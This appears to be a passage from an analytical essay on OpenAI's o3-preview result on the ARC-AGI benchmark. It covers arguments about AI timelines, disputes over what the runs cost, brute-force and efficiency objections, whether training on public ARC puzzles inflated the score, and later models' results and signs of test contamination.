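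Even an accurate figure would describe only one interval. Mowshowitz expected a similar jump to take substantially longer unless o3 itself sped up the research. He argued that OpenAI had got much of the gain by spending over $1,000 per task, a step it could not repeat many more times, and that early improvements to a new method are the easiest to find.

His point about spending does not fit the ARC scores well, since o3-preview made about four-fifths of its gain over o1 in the low-compute run. His point about easy early improvements is harder to dismiss.

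### How far the training method reaches

The claim that OpenAI could repeat its success depends on the supply of problems for reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model's successful attempts, so a developer needs problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a maths question with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The developer can then train the model again with harder problems and more computing power.

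A participant in *o3* thought the best argument for optimism was that OpenAI had quickly improved on a fairly diverse range of checkable tasks. The participant inferred that OpenAI probably had a procedure it could scale up, and saw no clear reason for that procedure to stop working before the model was far better than people at such tasks. Another participant added, and the first agreed, that developers would need a way to generate new problems automatically, because the supply of problems would limit the gain if people had to write them.

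This argument does not cover work that a computer cannot check, such as judging a business plan or choosing a research question. The step from checkable tasks to everything else is the weakest in the short-timeline case. Participants in the thread suggested two ways the gains might spread. A language model could judge a hundred business plans and pick the best, or a model trained on maths and programming might learn to recognise promising lines of thought in general.

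The evidence at the time gave limited support to either idea. One participant summarised informal comparisons in which o1 was far ahead of ordinary language models at maths and programming but at best level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet elsewhere. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* later reported the same pattern, with o1's largest gains over GPT-4o in areas where a computer can check the answers. Shlegeris noticed that o3's performance was uneven even within technical work, as far more people could beat its 72% on SWE-bench than could match its 25% on FrontierMath.

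The ARC-AGI result could not settle whether the gains would spread to tasks without exact answers. ARC puzzles are neither maths nor programming, but they do have exact answers, and OpenAI had included some of the public training set in o3-preview's training. The range of tasks the models could handle did begin to widen in 2025. SemiAnalysis described the released o3 zooming in on a photograph, reasoning about it and running calculations to work out where it was taken.

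The short-timeline argument can also rest on a smaller claim, that AI can speed up AI research. Progress could then be fast even if models remained poor at much else. Much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results. Mowshowitz thought o3 might plausibly be at AGI level in coding alone, and called coding "the important one" for this reason. Another participant expected unreliability to keep AI out of most jobs for longer than enthusiasts thought, but said AI research might be an exception. Bengio, more cautiously, wrote that the o3 results made it more important to understand how developers' own use of AI affects the speed of development.

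Bengio's forecast of rapid progress held up. His group later published a shorter update to its annual report, and explained in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. This supports his forecast, but not any particular explanation for the progress.

### The same jump as evidence against scaling

Chollet's first comments sounded like support for short timelines. He called o3 a surprising advance and a "qualitative shift", and wrote that people would have to revise all their intuitions about what AI can do. But he also argued that o3's lead over the GPT models "proves that architecture is everything". He wrote that nobody could have got these results by putting more computing power into GPT-4. He added that training bigger versions of the same design on more data, as companies had done from 2019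 to 2023, was not enough, and that further progress would depend on new ideas.

Knoop made the point more sharply in June 2025, writing for ARC Prize that o3-preview had "marked the end of AGI scaling exclusively through pre-training", and that the industry had led the public to believe this moment would never come. Every major laboratory had since adopted models that reason at length before answering. He also rejected what he called a new narrative, that giving models more computing power when they answer would lead to AGI. All reasoning models had scored poorly on ARC-AGI-2, which convinced him that AGI still needed new ideas. ARC Prize runs a contest to encourage such ideas, so Knoop and Chollet had a stake in this reading, much as OpenAI's staff had in theirs.

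The case against pre-training needs evidence beyond the success of reasoning models, because one method can succeed without another failing. Some comes from GPT-4o, which scored only 5% on ARC-AGI-1 after four years of growth in model size. ARC Prize's results from June 2025 include a closer comparison, between two xAI models. Grok 3, tested as an ordinary language model, scored 5.5%, while the smaller Grok 3 Mini, which reasons before answering, scored 16.5% at almost the same cost, about one cent per puzzle. On this test, at least, training a model to reason helped far more than making it bigger.

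Chollet's broader wording is harder to defend. Greenblatt had raised GPT-4o's score to 43% by having it write thousands of programs for each puzzle, so extra computing power did help an existing model a great deal when used this way. "Architecture" is also a questionable word for what changed. If o3 was o1's method on a larger scale, as OpenAI's staff described it, the company may have changed the training and left the network's design mostly the same.

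Pre-training may even have contributed to the jump, if o3 had a larger base model. One participant in *o3* thought the base model was probably the same as o1's, because the leaked price of $60 per million tokens was the same. Another replied that OpenAI was selling GPT-4o's output for $10 per million, so at $60 it could have run a much larger model and still covered its costs.

Knoop's account of what the industry had believed is also too simple. Patel's friends in the field, for example, had expected developers to add reinforcement learning to scaling, which is roughly what OpenAI then did. The result was evidence against relying on pre-training alone, but many people who expected short timelines had not done so.

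### Whether more training and more samples count as scaling

The short-timeline reply to Chollet and Knoop is that reinforcement learning and sampling are also forms of scaling. OpenAI had reported in September 2024 that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer. For McAleese, the most important news about o3 was that developers could now improve performance by using more computing power when the model runs, "up to a very large scale". On this view, pre-training was only the first of several ways to turn computing power into ability.

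Mitchell, who was not a proponent of short timelines, had reached a related conclusion about the 2024 contest entries. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she suggested calling those results "the bitter lesson of ARC", alluding to an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that large amounts of data and computation beat built-in knowledge. Chollet had designed ARC to reward efficient learning, but the best entries had relied on extra training data and large numbers of candidate answers.

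Sampling is the less promising of the two methods. At o3-preview's rate of about 1.6 points per doubling, going from 87.5% to 100% would take nearly eight more doublings, or more than 200,000 samples per puzzle. A participant in the forum thread objected to sampling more generally, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over every later use of the model, but has to pay for extra samples on every question.

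Others answered that a company can recover some of this cost by training its next model on the best answers, so that the new model learns to produce in one attempt answers that previously took many. AlphaZero improved this way, using the results of its own searches to train the network that guided later ones. If the same process works for language models, sampling becomes part of training, and users no longer bear its full cost. The short-timeline reply therefore depends mainly on how much reinforcement learning can improve models, and in December 2024 OpenAI gave no figures that would have let outsiders estimate this.

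What o3 is called may matter less for timelines than either side suggested. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *o3*, tobycrisford, had found Chollet's case against language models convincing. He noticed that Chollet described o3 as a fundamentally different kind of system rather than admit to being wrong. To tobycrisford, this "amounts to the same thing" when judging how significant o3 was.

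Chollet's reading supports a long timeline only if one also assumes that new ideas will arrive slowly, and recent events gave little reason to assume that. In June 2024 he had called adding reasoning to language models the hard part of the problem, and by his own account OpenAI had done it by December.

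## The objection that the score was bought with computing power

In its high-compute run, o3-preview generated about 57 million tokens per puzzle, and critics argued that OpenAI had in effect bought the score. They used the word "cost" to make three separate claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others. The first is that the model worked by brute force, trying huge numbers of possibilities with little reasoning. The second is that solving simple puzzles so inefficiently is not intelligence, whatever the method. The third is that the model was too expensive to be useful.

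### What the runs cost

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so the model had no price of its own. ARC Prize estimated its cost by multiplying the number of tokens by an assumed price, which it later changed twice while the number of tokens stayed the same. The table shows the cost of the 100 semi-private puzzles at each price.

| Date of estimate | Assumed price per million tokens | Low-compute run, per task | Low-compute run, total | High-compute run, per task | High-compute run, total |
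|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About $60 (same as o1) | $20 | $2,010 | $3,420 | $342,000 |
| March 2025 | About $600 (o1-pro) | $201 | $20,100 | $34,200 | $3.42 million |
| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $26.80 | $2,680 | $4,560 | $456,000 |

The low-compute run used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles. At $60 per million tokens, the run cost $2,010, or about $20 a puzzle. At $80 per million, it cost $2,680, or $26.80 a puzzle, which ARC Prize's table lists as $26.

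At first ARC Prize published no dollar figure for the high-compute run. The note that Willison copied on the day of the announcement stated only that it used 172 times the computing power of the low-compute run. Pfister and Jud put the cost at $346,000, or $3,460 a puzzle, which is 172 times ARC Prize's original total for the low-compute run. Scaling that total by the number of tokens gives almost the same figure.

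In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to using o1-pro's price to estimate o3's cost. According to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think*, Knoop told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer guide to o3's true cost because of the computing power o3 used while answering. But the new price may have overstated the cost. ARC Prize's count for o3-preview already included the tokens from every sample. If o1-pro cost ten times as much as o1 because it did more hidden work per billed token, using its price would have added a charge for hidden work that o3-preview may not have done.

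The current estimate uses the price of o3-pro, which OpenAI launched in June 2025. Willison noted that this was ten times what OpenAI charged for the released o3 after cutting its price by 80% that morning. At the released o3's price of $8 per million tokens, the low-compute run would have cost $2.68 a puzzle and the high-compute run $456. The released o3 was a different model, so these figures aren't the true cost either. But estimates for the same work can differ by a factor of 75, depending on the price used.

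The price also determined whether the low-compute run qualified for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states the rule that only systems costing less than $10,000 to run appear. At $2,010 the low-compute run qualified, and ARC Prize gave it first place. At the March price it would have cost $20,100, twice the limit, but ARC Prize kept it on the chart at $200 a task. It is now back under the limit at $2,680. The high-compute run cost at least 34 times the limit at every price.

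Toby Ord (2025), a senior researcher at Oxford University, read the rule differently in a thread on X on 2 April. He took the limit to be $10,000 per task and inferred that the high-compute run had disappeared from the chart because its cost had risen from $3,000 to $30,000 per task. His reading would explain why the low-compute run stayed, but it does not fit ARC Prize's wording.

One row of ARC Prize's current table still uses the March price. It lists the low-compute run on the 400 public puzzles at $66,772, or $167 a puzzle. The original figure was $6,677. At $80 per million tokens, the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900, or $22 a puzzle. The model used slightly fewer tokens per public puzzle than per semi-private puzzle, but the table makes the public ones look six times as expensive.

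The cost of having people solve the puzzles is also uncertain. In December 2024 ARC Prize said it had paid people about $5 a puzzle. In March 2025 it reported $17 a puzzle, based on a new study in which it paid people $115 to $150 to attend and $5 for each puzzle they solved. Part of that money went on attracting enough people, since only 70% of those who registered turned up. ARC Prize thought $2 to $5 was closer to the real minimum. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) estimates $0.30 to $0.60, assuming one or two minutes' work at the median wage.

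On ARC Prize's current estimate, the low-compute run cost about five times as much as a person at $5 a puzzle, or 1.6 times as much as a person at $17. That run also scored higher than the average member of the human panel. The high-compute run cost at least 200 times the $17 figure at every price ARC Prize has used.

### Whether the model was too expensive to use

The press made the price claim within days. Landymore wrote in *OpenAI's Latest AI Can Cost More Than $1,000 Per Query* that o3's one big drawback was the "ungodly sums of money" it cost to run. This was true of the high-compute run but not of the low-compute run, which achieved most of the gain over o1.

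Chollet agreed that even the low-compute run was not yet economical, but he expected costs to fall a great deal over the following months and years, so the dispute was about how fast they would fall. Ord made a forecast that January in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay published by Forethought. He compared the high-compute run's cost of about $3,000 a puzzle with $3 for an untrained person, a thousand times less. Better algorithms had been cutting the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, and the price of computing power had been falling by a factor of 1.4 a year. Together these cut costs about fourfold a year, which would close the gap in five years. His best guess was that AI would score above 88% at human cost in less than six years.

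He concluded that o3-preview showed the performance that ordinary progress would make affordable in 2030. He argued that anyone who thought the jump from 32% to 88% represented three months' progress would overestimate what came next.

Many people told Ord that the price would soon come down. In his April thread he replied that he had checked, and ARC Prize's estimate of it had risen tenfold. No customer had ever paid either price. He also said he was more impressed by o3-mini, a smaller model that used about a thousandth of the computing power. In ARC Prize's March figures, o3-mini on its high setting scored 35%, slightly above the full o1's 32%, at $0.41 a puzzle.

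Later prices tested the forecast. The table lists scores on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, with o3-preview at its current estimated price.

| System | Reported | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, high-compute run | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3-preview, low-compute run | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26.80 |
| Released o3 (high) | June 2025 | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| o3-pro (high) | June 2025 | 59.3% | $4.16 |
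| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 80% | $1.47 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | December 2025 | 87.5% | $44.26 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

Tests of the released o3 did not resolve this objection. ARC Prize found that it cost one fifty-fourth as much as the low-compute run but scored 15 points lower, partly because the two models differed. Using o3-pro cost eight times more but did not raise the score.

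GPT-5.2 Pro's result in December 2025 was a much clearer answer to the objection. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports a verified score of 90.5% and a cost reduction of about 390-fold from o3-preview. Vahdati and colleagues give the cost as $11.64 a task. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites ARC Prize's leaderboard for the same score and a cost of $11.65.

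The factor of 390 depends on the price assumed for o3-preview. ARC Prize adopted the $80 price on 10 December, the day before OpenAI's announcement. The factor would have been about 290 at the original price and about 2,900 at the March price. The saving was very large at all three prices, but GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than Ord's figure of $3 for a person.

Two months later the gap had closed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% for $1.88 a task, and ARC Prize reported 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a task, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Ord's forecast of less than six years was correct as worded, but his central estimate of five years was far too long, since it took 13 months. If costs had fallen fourfold each year, they would have dropped about fivefold between o3-preview and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On ARC Prize's current figures they fell nearly 9,000-fold,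 while the score rose by more than 10 points.

The survey by Vahdati and colleagues lists Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 84.7% for $0.17 a task, which is less than their low estimate for a person, although they also write that AI systems need 10 to 100 times the human cost for comparable performance.

These figures are an answer to the price claim for ARC-AGI-1, but weaker evidence that the cost of reasoning in general fell as quickly. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that laboratories had begun tuning their systems to the test. If newer models had seen many more ARC puzzles, the cost of solving such puzzles could have fallen more than the cost of solving unfamiliar problems.

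The price claim also had a weakness that would remain even if prices never fell, because an expensive answer is worth buying if it is valuable enough. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* grants that steeply rising costs would probably limit everyday use, but suggests that a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Its author did not know whether such thresholds exist. The coloured grids that answer ARC tasks are not worth thousands of dollars, so ARC scores could not show whether the same spending would be worthwhile elsewhere.

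### Whether it was brute force

Chollet described o3 as a search through possible chains of thought, which reminded Willison of a brute-force chess computer. Pfister and Jud called the method massive trialling. Chollet rejected this reading of his account, writing in the report on the test that the scores "aren't just the result of applying brute force compute".

Brute force fairly describes how OpenAI gained the last 12 points of o3-preview's score, but not how the model earned the first 75.7. With six samples per puzzle, it solved about three-quarters of the set for $2,680, or some $35 for each puzzle solved. The high-compute run added $453,000 to the bill and solved about 12 more puzzles, at roughly $38,000 each.

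In his January essay, Ord pointed out that on OpenAI's charts each equal gain in score required multiplying the computing power. He called this the "characteristic signature of brute force", but added that refined methods can have it too. He compared the charts with results from *Large Language Monkeys*, an experiment in which researchers ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Between scores of about 20% and 80%, the resulting curves looked much like OpenAI's, so such a chart can't be used to tell a reasoning model from repeated guessing. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

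A fairer test would compare o3-preview with o1 at the same cost, and Ord noted that the published results did not include this comparison. After the March revision made o3-preview ten times more expensive, he thought its low-compute score lay barely above the trend of the o1 models, so most of the improvement might have come from spending more. He added that training on ARC puzzles could easily account for the rest.

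This argument depended on the o1-pro price. At $60 per million tokens, o1 and o3-preview had the same rate, so comparing their costs meant comparing how many tokens they generated. At $600, part of the difference came from the higher price per token. ARC Prize's March table also fits Ord's description poorly. It provisionally listed o1-pro at about 50% for roughly $200 a task, and it listed o3-preview at 75.7% for the same $200. The later return to a much lower price weakened his case further.

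In 2026, Vahdati and colleagues argued that the 390-fold fall in cost between o3-preview and GPT-5.2 Pro probably came from running fewer attempts in parallel rather than from a breakthrough in method. They cite o3-preview's two runs, in which using 6 samples instead of 1,024 cut the cost by a factor of about 170. But using fewer samples also lowered o3-preview's score by almost 12 points, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored 3 points higher than o3-preview's high-compute run.

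Judging roughly from OpenAI's prices, the saving did not come from cheaper tokens. GPT-5.2 Pro's output costs $168 per million tokens, about twice the rate now assumed for o3-preview. At GPT-5.2 Pro's rate, $11.64 buys at most 69,000 tokens, not much more than o3-preview wrote in a single sample.

The Pro model may also do parallel work that does not appear in its token count. Suppose its whole premium over the ordinary GPT-5.2, which costs $14 per million tokens, pays for hidden attempts. The same money would then cover about 830,000 tokens, roughly what o3-preview used for 15 samples. At the rate o3-preview improved between its two runs, it would have scored about 78% with 15 samples, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%. Fewer attempts therefore explain part of the saving, but each attempt must also have become much better, through stronger reasoning, greater familiarity with ARC puzzles or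 both.

Long reasoning doesn't always mean that a problem is hard, either. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. A large token count may only mean that a system was set to keep checking its work.

None of this reveals how o3-preview itself worked, but later models have scored above 87.5% with far fewer than 57 million tokens a puzzle. Given that and the six-sample result, the brute-force claim can apply only to the extra points from the high-compute run.

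### Whether inefficient solving counts as intelligence

Ord calculated in his thread that, in the high-compute run, o3-preview made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages per attempt. That comes to some 43 million words per puzzle, about the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, for a puzzle his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes. He granted that this was "something" but said it was "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

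ARC Prize had taken a similar position in March, when it wrote that solving ARC-AGI by brute-force search "would not represent true intelligence". Knoop added in June that developers can "buy" extra accuracy, and that scores published without costs were "marketing, not science". Pfister and Jud went further and concluded that o3's performance was due to knowledge and computing power, not intelligence.

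Their conclusion is stronger than their definition supports. They define an agent as more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves diverse goals with little knowledge, and they say that intelligence comes in degrees. By that definition, poor efficiency makes a system less intelligent but does not show that it has no intelligence. To reach the stronger conclusion, they also need their account of o3 as a search through known operations, which does not fit the low-compute run well. ARC Prize drew a more moderate conclusion, describing o3-preview as having gone from "zero to one" in fluid intelligence, the ability to handle new problems, while remaining highly inefficient.

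It is also hard to decide which resource to count. Measured in dollars, o3-preview became ten times less efficient in March 2025 and more than seven times more efficient that December, although nobody changed the model. Measured in time, the low-compute run was faster than Ord's child, at 1.3 minutes a puzzle. Measured in energy, people are far more efficient. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that a human brain uses about 2,400 joules on a puzzle and that AI systems use a million to ten million times more. In his 2019 definition, Chollet mainly counted information.

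If the objection is about running costs, cheaper models weaken it. Someone who denied that o3-preview was intelligent because it cost thousands of dollars a puzzle needs another reason to deny it of a model that scores 98% for 52 cents a puzzle. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that closing the efficiency gap on the first two versions of ARC-AGI still depended on "fundamental science and new ideas". Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by December, four open-source contest entries that could run offline had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* counts a system's moves instead of its costs, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the median person on that measure on 96% of levels.

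The version of the objection about learning still holds, because the cost per task leaves out the cost of training. Pfister and Jud made this point about the ARC contests, which limited the computing power an entry could use on the test but not what its developers had used beforehand. Later contests support their point. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, whereas people solve such puzzles without any practice. A system can therefore be cheap to run because it has already had a great deal of practice, and a lower price per puzzle doesn't show how much.

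## The objection that o3-preview had trained on ARC puzzles

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC's public training set, or 300 of the 400 puzzles. Sceptics said this made the scores a poor comparison with those of people or earlier language models. Defenders replied that the rules allowed it, which was easy to check. Outsiders could not tell how much training on the 300 puzzles had helped.

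### What OpenAI disclosed

ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" and explained in a short note that OpenAI had trained it on 75% of ARC's public training set. It added that it had not yet tested a version without the ARC training, and that OpenAI had shared no further details. ARC Prize updated the prices on the same page a year later but left the note unchanged.

"Tuned" can mean giving a finished model a last round of training for one test, which produces a specialist version, or mixing the test's practice puzzles into the model's general training data. OpenAI staff described the second. They said the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the final model had received no extra training for the test. This left open whether OpenAI had used the puzzles in reinforcement learning. A model could learn much more from three hundred puzzles through repeated, rewarded attempts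 than by reading them once as text.

In April 2025 ARC Prize described the disclosure differently, as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", and The Decoder repeated this wording. Taken literally, it means more puzzles, 600 of the 800 public ones, and at least 200 of those would have to come from the public evaluation set. The December wording is more specific and was written closer to the event, so it is probably accurate. If the April wording were right, o3-preview's scores on the public evaluation set would show very little, but its semi-private scores would still count.

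### The sceptics' case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, responded the day after the announcement in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*. He called the best results "truly impressive" but complained that OpenAI had not revealed what it had trained the model on. The demonstration had covered mathematics, programming and ARC's puzzles, all areas where a developer can predict roughly what the problems will look like and generate many similar ones for training. Marcus suspected that o3 would work well where this was possible and less well elsewhere. He had argued for 26 years that neural networks handle new cases much better when those cases resemble their training data.

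By the time of Marcus's second post, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, the argument had turned to the training puzzles. Marcus accepted that the test was legitimate under its own rules, but he objected to the impression OpenAI had given. He thought an ordinary viewer of the live stream would assume that the model had taken the test without practice, seeing only a few examples per puzzle, as a person would. He also thought Altman had added to the confusion by saying that OpenAI had not targeted the test. Altman's remark was muddled, and some listeners heard him say that OpenAI did target it but had done no special work. Marcus also argued that people do not need hundreds of practice puzzles. He quoted Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that models close to AGI would not need training on any particular task.

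The charts drew criticism too. Knoop's list in Interconnects put "o3 tuned" at 76% and 87%, after GPT and o1 models without that label. The list was accurate, but it included no untuned o3 or tuned o1, so readers could not separate the effect of the new model from the effect of training on the puzzles. Marcus added that both OpenAI's chart and Chollet's left out competing research systems. One from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT had scored about halfway between o1 and o3, so o3's lead over the field was smaller than it looked.

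The forum post *arc agi is a genuine agi test but o3 cheated* went further and argued that o3 had trained on the test itself. Based on what OpenAI disclosed, this is wrong, because the 300 puzzles came from the set published for practice and none of them counted towards the score. The training data for the earlier models, GPT-4o and o1, probably also included some of the public puzzles from the internet.

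Mitchell's objection was broader. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she listed the assumptions that had made ARC interesting to her, including that a solver should need little or no training on this kind of puzzle. The 2024 contest winners had already disappointed her because they relied on extra training data and test-time training. As far as she could tell, o3 had received less of this help than they had, but she asked in a footnote whether it could do as well without the ARC training.

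Mitchell was more concerned about whether o3 had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles. Her example was a program that DeepMind trained to play Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. The program got very high scores, but it did far worse when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It seemed to have learned particular arrangements of pixels without any concept of a paddle or a ball. Mitchell wanted to see o3 face similar changes, such as variations on a puzzle it had solved or the same concept in a different setting. Unlike arguments about fairness, these tests could show whether the training had produced anything general.

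### The replies

One reply is that the training set is meant to be trained on. Chollet's 2019 rules assumed this, and he and his colleagues repeated it in January 2026, so Mitchell's standard is stricter than the test's own. If OpenAI's disclosure was complete, the company also stayed within the limits Chollet had described to Patel six months before the result. This answers the charge of cheating, but training on ARC puzzles may still change what the score means.

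Defenders also pointed out that ARC Prize had scored the model on unpublished puzzles. Some critics suspected OpenAI of training on those too, since its earlier models had been tested on this semi-private set. No evidence of such training has appeared, and the company would have had to work out the answers itself. It should also have raised o3-preview's score on the semi-private set above its score on the public evaluation set, but the semi-private score was slightly lower. This is weak evidence against the suspicion, since the two sets differ in difficulty.

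Contest entrants had trained on the same puzzles, usually far more intensively, and the 2024 prize-winning entry reached 53.5%. Practice on ARC alone had not been enough to reach o3-preview's level. However, those entries had to run on a single old graphics processor, so their scores do not show how much a large model could gain from 300 puzzles.

The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's top paper award in 2025, later scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and no pre-training on language (ARC Prize, 2025). GPT-4o, despite its broad general knowledge, had scored under 10% with a simple prompt. A system can therefore score fairly high on these puzzles without broad ability, which supports the sceptics' view of the test, though not their suspicions about o3-preview.

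### What the released o3 could show

In April 2025 OpenAI released a model called o3 that seemed to offer the missing comparison. The company told ARC Prize it had not trained the model directly on ARC, although some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are public. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had not even trained it on ARC's training set.

ARC Prize tested the released o3 on the semi-private set at three reasoning settings. It scored 41% on low and 53% on medium. On medium it answered only 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. It scored about 57% on the puzzles it answered.

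At high reasoning effort, most attempts failed or timed out. The model answered 37 puzzles and got 82% right, but ARC Prize warned against using this figure because earlier answers were more often correct and the unanswered puzzles tended to be harder. ARC Prize later obtained a complete result of 60.8%.

In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, Marcus (2025) treated the April scores as a failure to reproduce the December result. He wrote that he was getting "Theranos vibes", a reference to the company that misled investors about its blood tests. He also noted that the MIT laboratory had reported 61% the previous November, though he was not sure that the measures were the same. He was right that customers could not buy the system OpenAI had shown in the live stream. But the April test was not a replication, because it used a different system. Besides the change in training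 data, the released o3 accepted images, had less computing power available and had received extra training for chat and other products. The Decoder adds that it was a smaller model.

Computing power could explain part of the 15-point gap between o3-preview's low-compute run and the released o3 at its high setting. Judging by their costs at the same price per token, the low-compute run used roughly five times as many tokens per puzzle. Each doubling of compute added 1.6 points for o3-preview and three for Greenblatt's method, so the extra tokens would account for between four and seven points. The remaining 8 to 11 points or so could come from the model's size, its product training, training on ARC puzzles, and luck, but we can't separate these effects using the published scores.

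Still, the release suggests that the ARC training added no more than roughly 15 points to o3-preview's low-compute score, if the other differences lowered the released o3's score or left it unchanged. That condition may not hold, because OpenAI had four more months to improve the model. The released o3 also scored 29 points above the full o1, about two-thirds of o3-preview's low-compute lead over o1. A model without direct ARC training could therefore make most of the same advance.

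### The comparison that would separate the causes

In December 2024, critics had suggested that a better test would be for OpenAI to present results for the model without the ARC training. Marcus credited the idea to the researcher Adan Becerra and reported that Chollet publicly agreed.

To do this properly, OpenAI would take one partly trained model and complete its training twice, once with the 300 puzzles and once with the same amount of other material. It would also remove any copies of ARC puzzles from the rest of the data. ARC Prize would then test both versions on the same unpublished puzzles, with the same prompt and number of samples. The table compares this with what was available. All the gaps are calculated from the low-compute run.

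| Comparison | Gap | Same model design? | Same computing power? | Difference in ARC training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview and full o1 | 44 points | No | No | Only o3-preview had known ARC training |
| o3-preview and the 2024 prize-winning entry | 22 points, on different puzzles | No | No | Both trained on ARC, by different methods |
| o3-preview and released o3 (high) | 15 points | No | No | Only o3-preview trained on ARC directly |
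| o3-preview with and without the 300 puzzles | No published result | Yes | Yes | The only difference |

A hundred puzzles would be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If the two versions' results differed on 15 of them, the margin of error on the difference in scores would be about 7.5 points, so the test could detect a loss of 10 points but could easily miss a loss of three. Repeating the test with the puzzles in an unfamiliar format would show whether the practice had improved the model's reasoning or only familiarized it with ARC's grid format.

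### Signs that later models knew the test

In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think appeared to recognise ARC puzzles. The harness sent the model grids of digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those digits. Someone who knew the ten colours but not which digit each one matched would guess both correctly about once in 90 tries.

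The model's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC material. The colour code is public, so Google may not have added this material on purpose. The material also may not have included any semi-private puzzles, and knowing the colour names would not reveal a puzzle's rule.

ARC Prize drew a broader conclusion from this. Secret puzzles are a good defence against ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. But reasoning models can adapt what they know to problems some distance from their training data. If the secret puzzles are too similar to the public ones, a model that has learned from enough public material can do well on them without being equally good at unfamiliar problems. Chollet and colleagues asserted that this was happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they could not tell whether it was deliberate or how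 much it raised scores. They also regarded the underlying ability to adapt as real progress.

This weakens the reply that o3-preview's score must be sound because the test puzzles were unpublished. ARC Prize was about to launch ARC-AGI-3 and had a reason to declare the older tests no longer useful, but Chollet had already written in 2019 that overlap among the puzzles might allow shortcuts. How far this worry applies to o3-preview depends on whether training on 300 puzzles is enough to produce the effect, and the Gemini evidence cannot show whether it is.

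In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much models depend on ARC's usual format. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle's rule unchanged, and gave both versions to GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, its score on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 fell from 79% to 65%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from 23% to 15%.

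They concluded that the model had overfitted to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. Alternatively, any grid of punctuation marks may be harder for models to read, because digits are much more common in tables and code. Testing a model with no ARC training would show which explanation is right, but the experiment, which they call preliminary, did not include one. Even with symbols instead of digits, GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so familiarity with the digits can explain only a small part of that score.

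### Whether the models used the intended rules

Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, took up her question about abstraction in their main study. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles with 480 test grids, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They asked the released o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for an answer grid and a description of the rule in words. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or wrong. They compared the results with answers and rules that people had given in an earlier study.

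The models' figures below are for puzzles given as text, with a medium amount of reasoning and the option to run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Released o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73% | About 7% |

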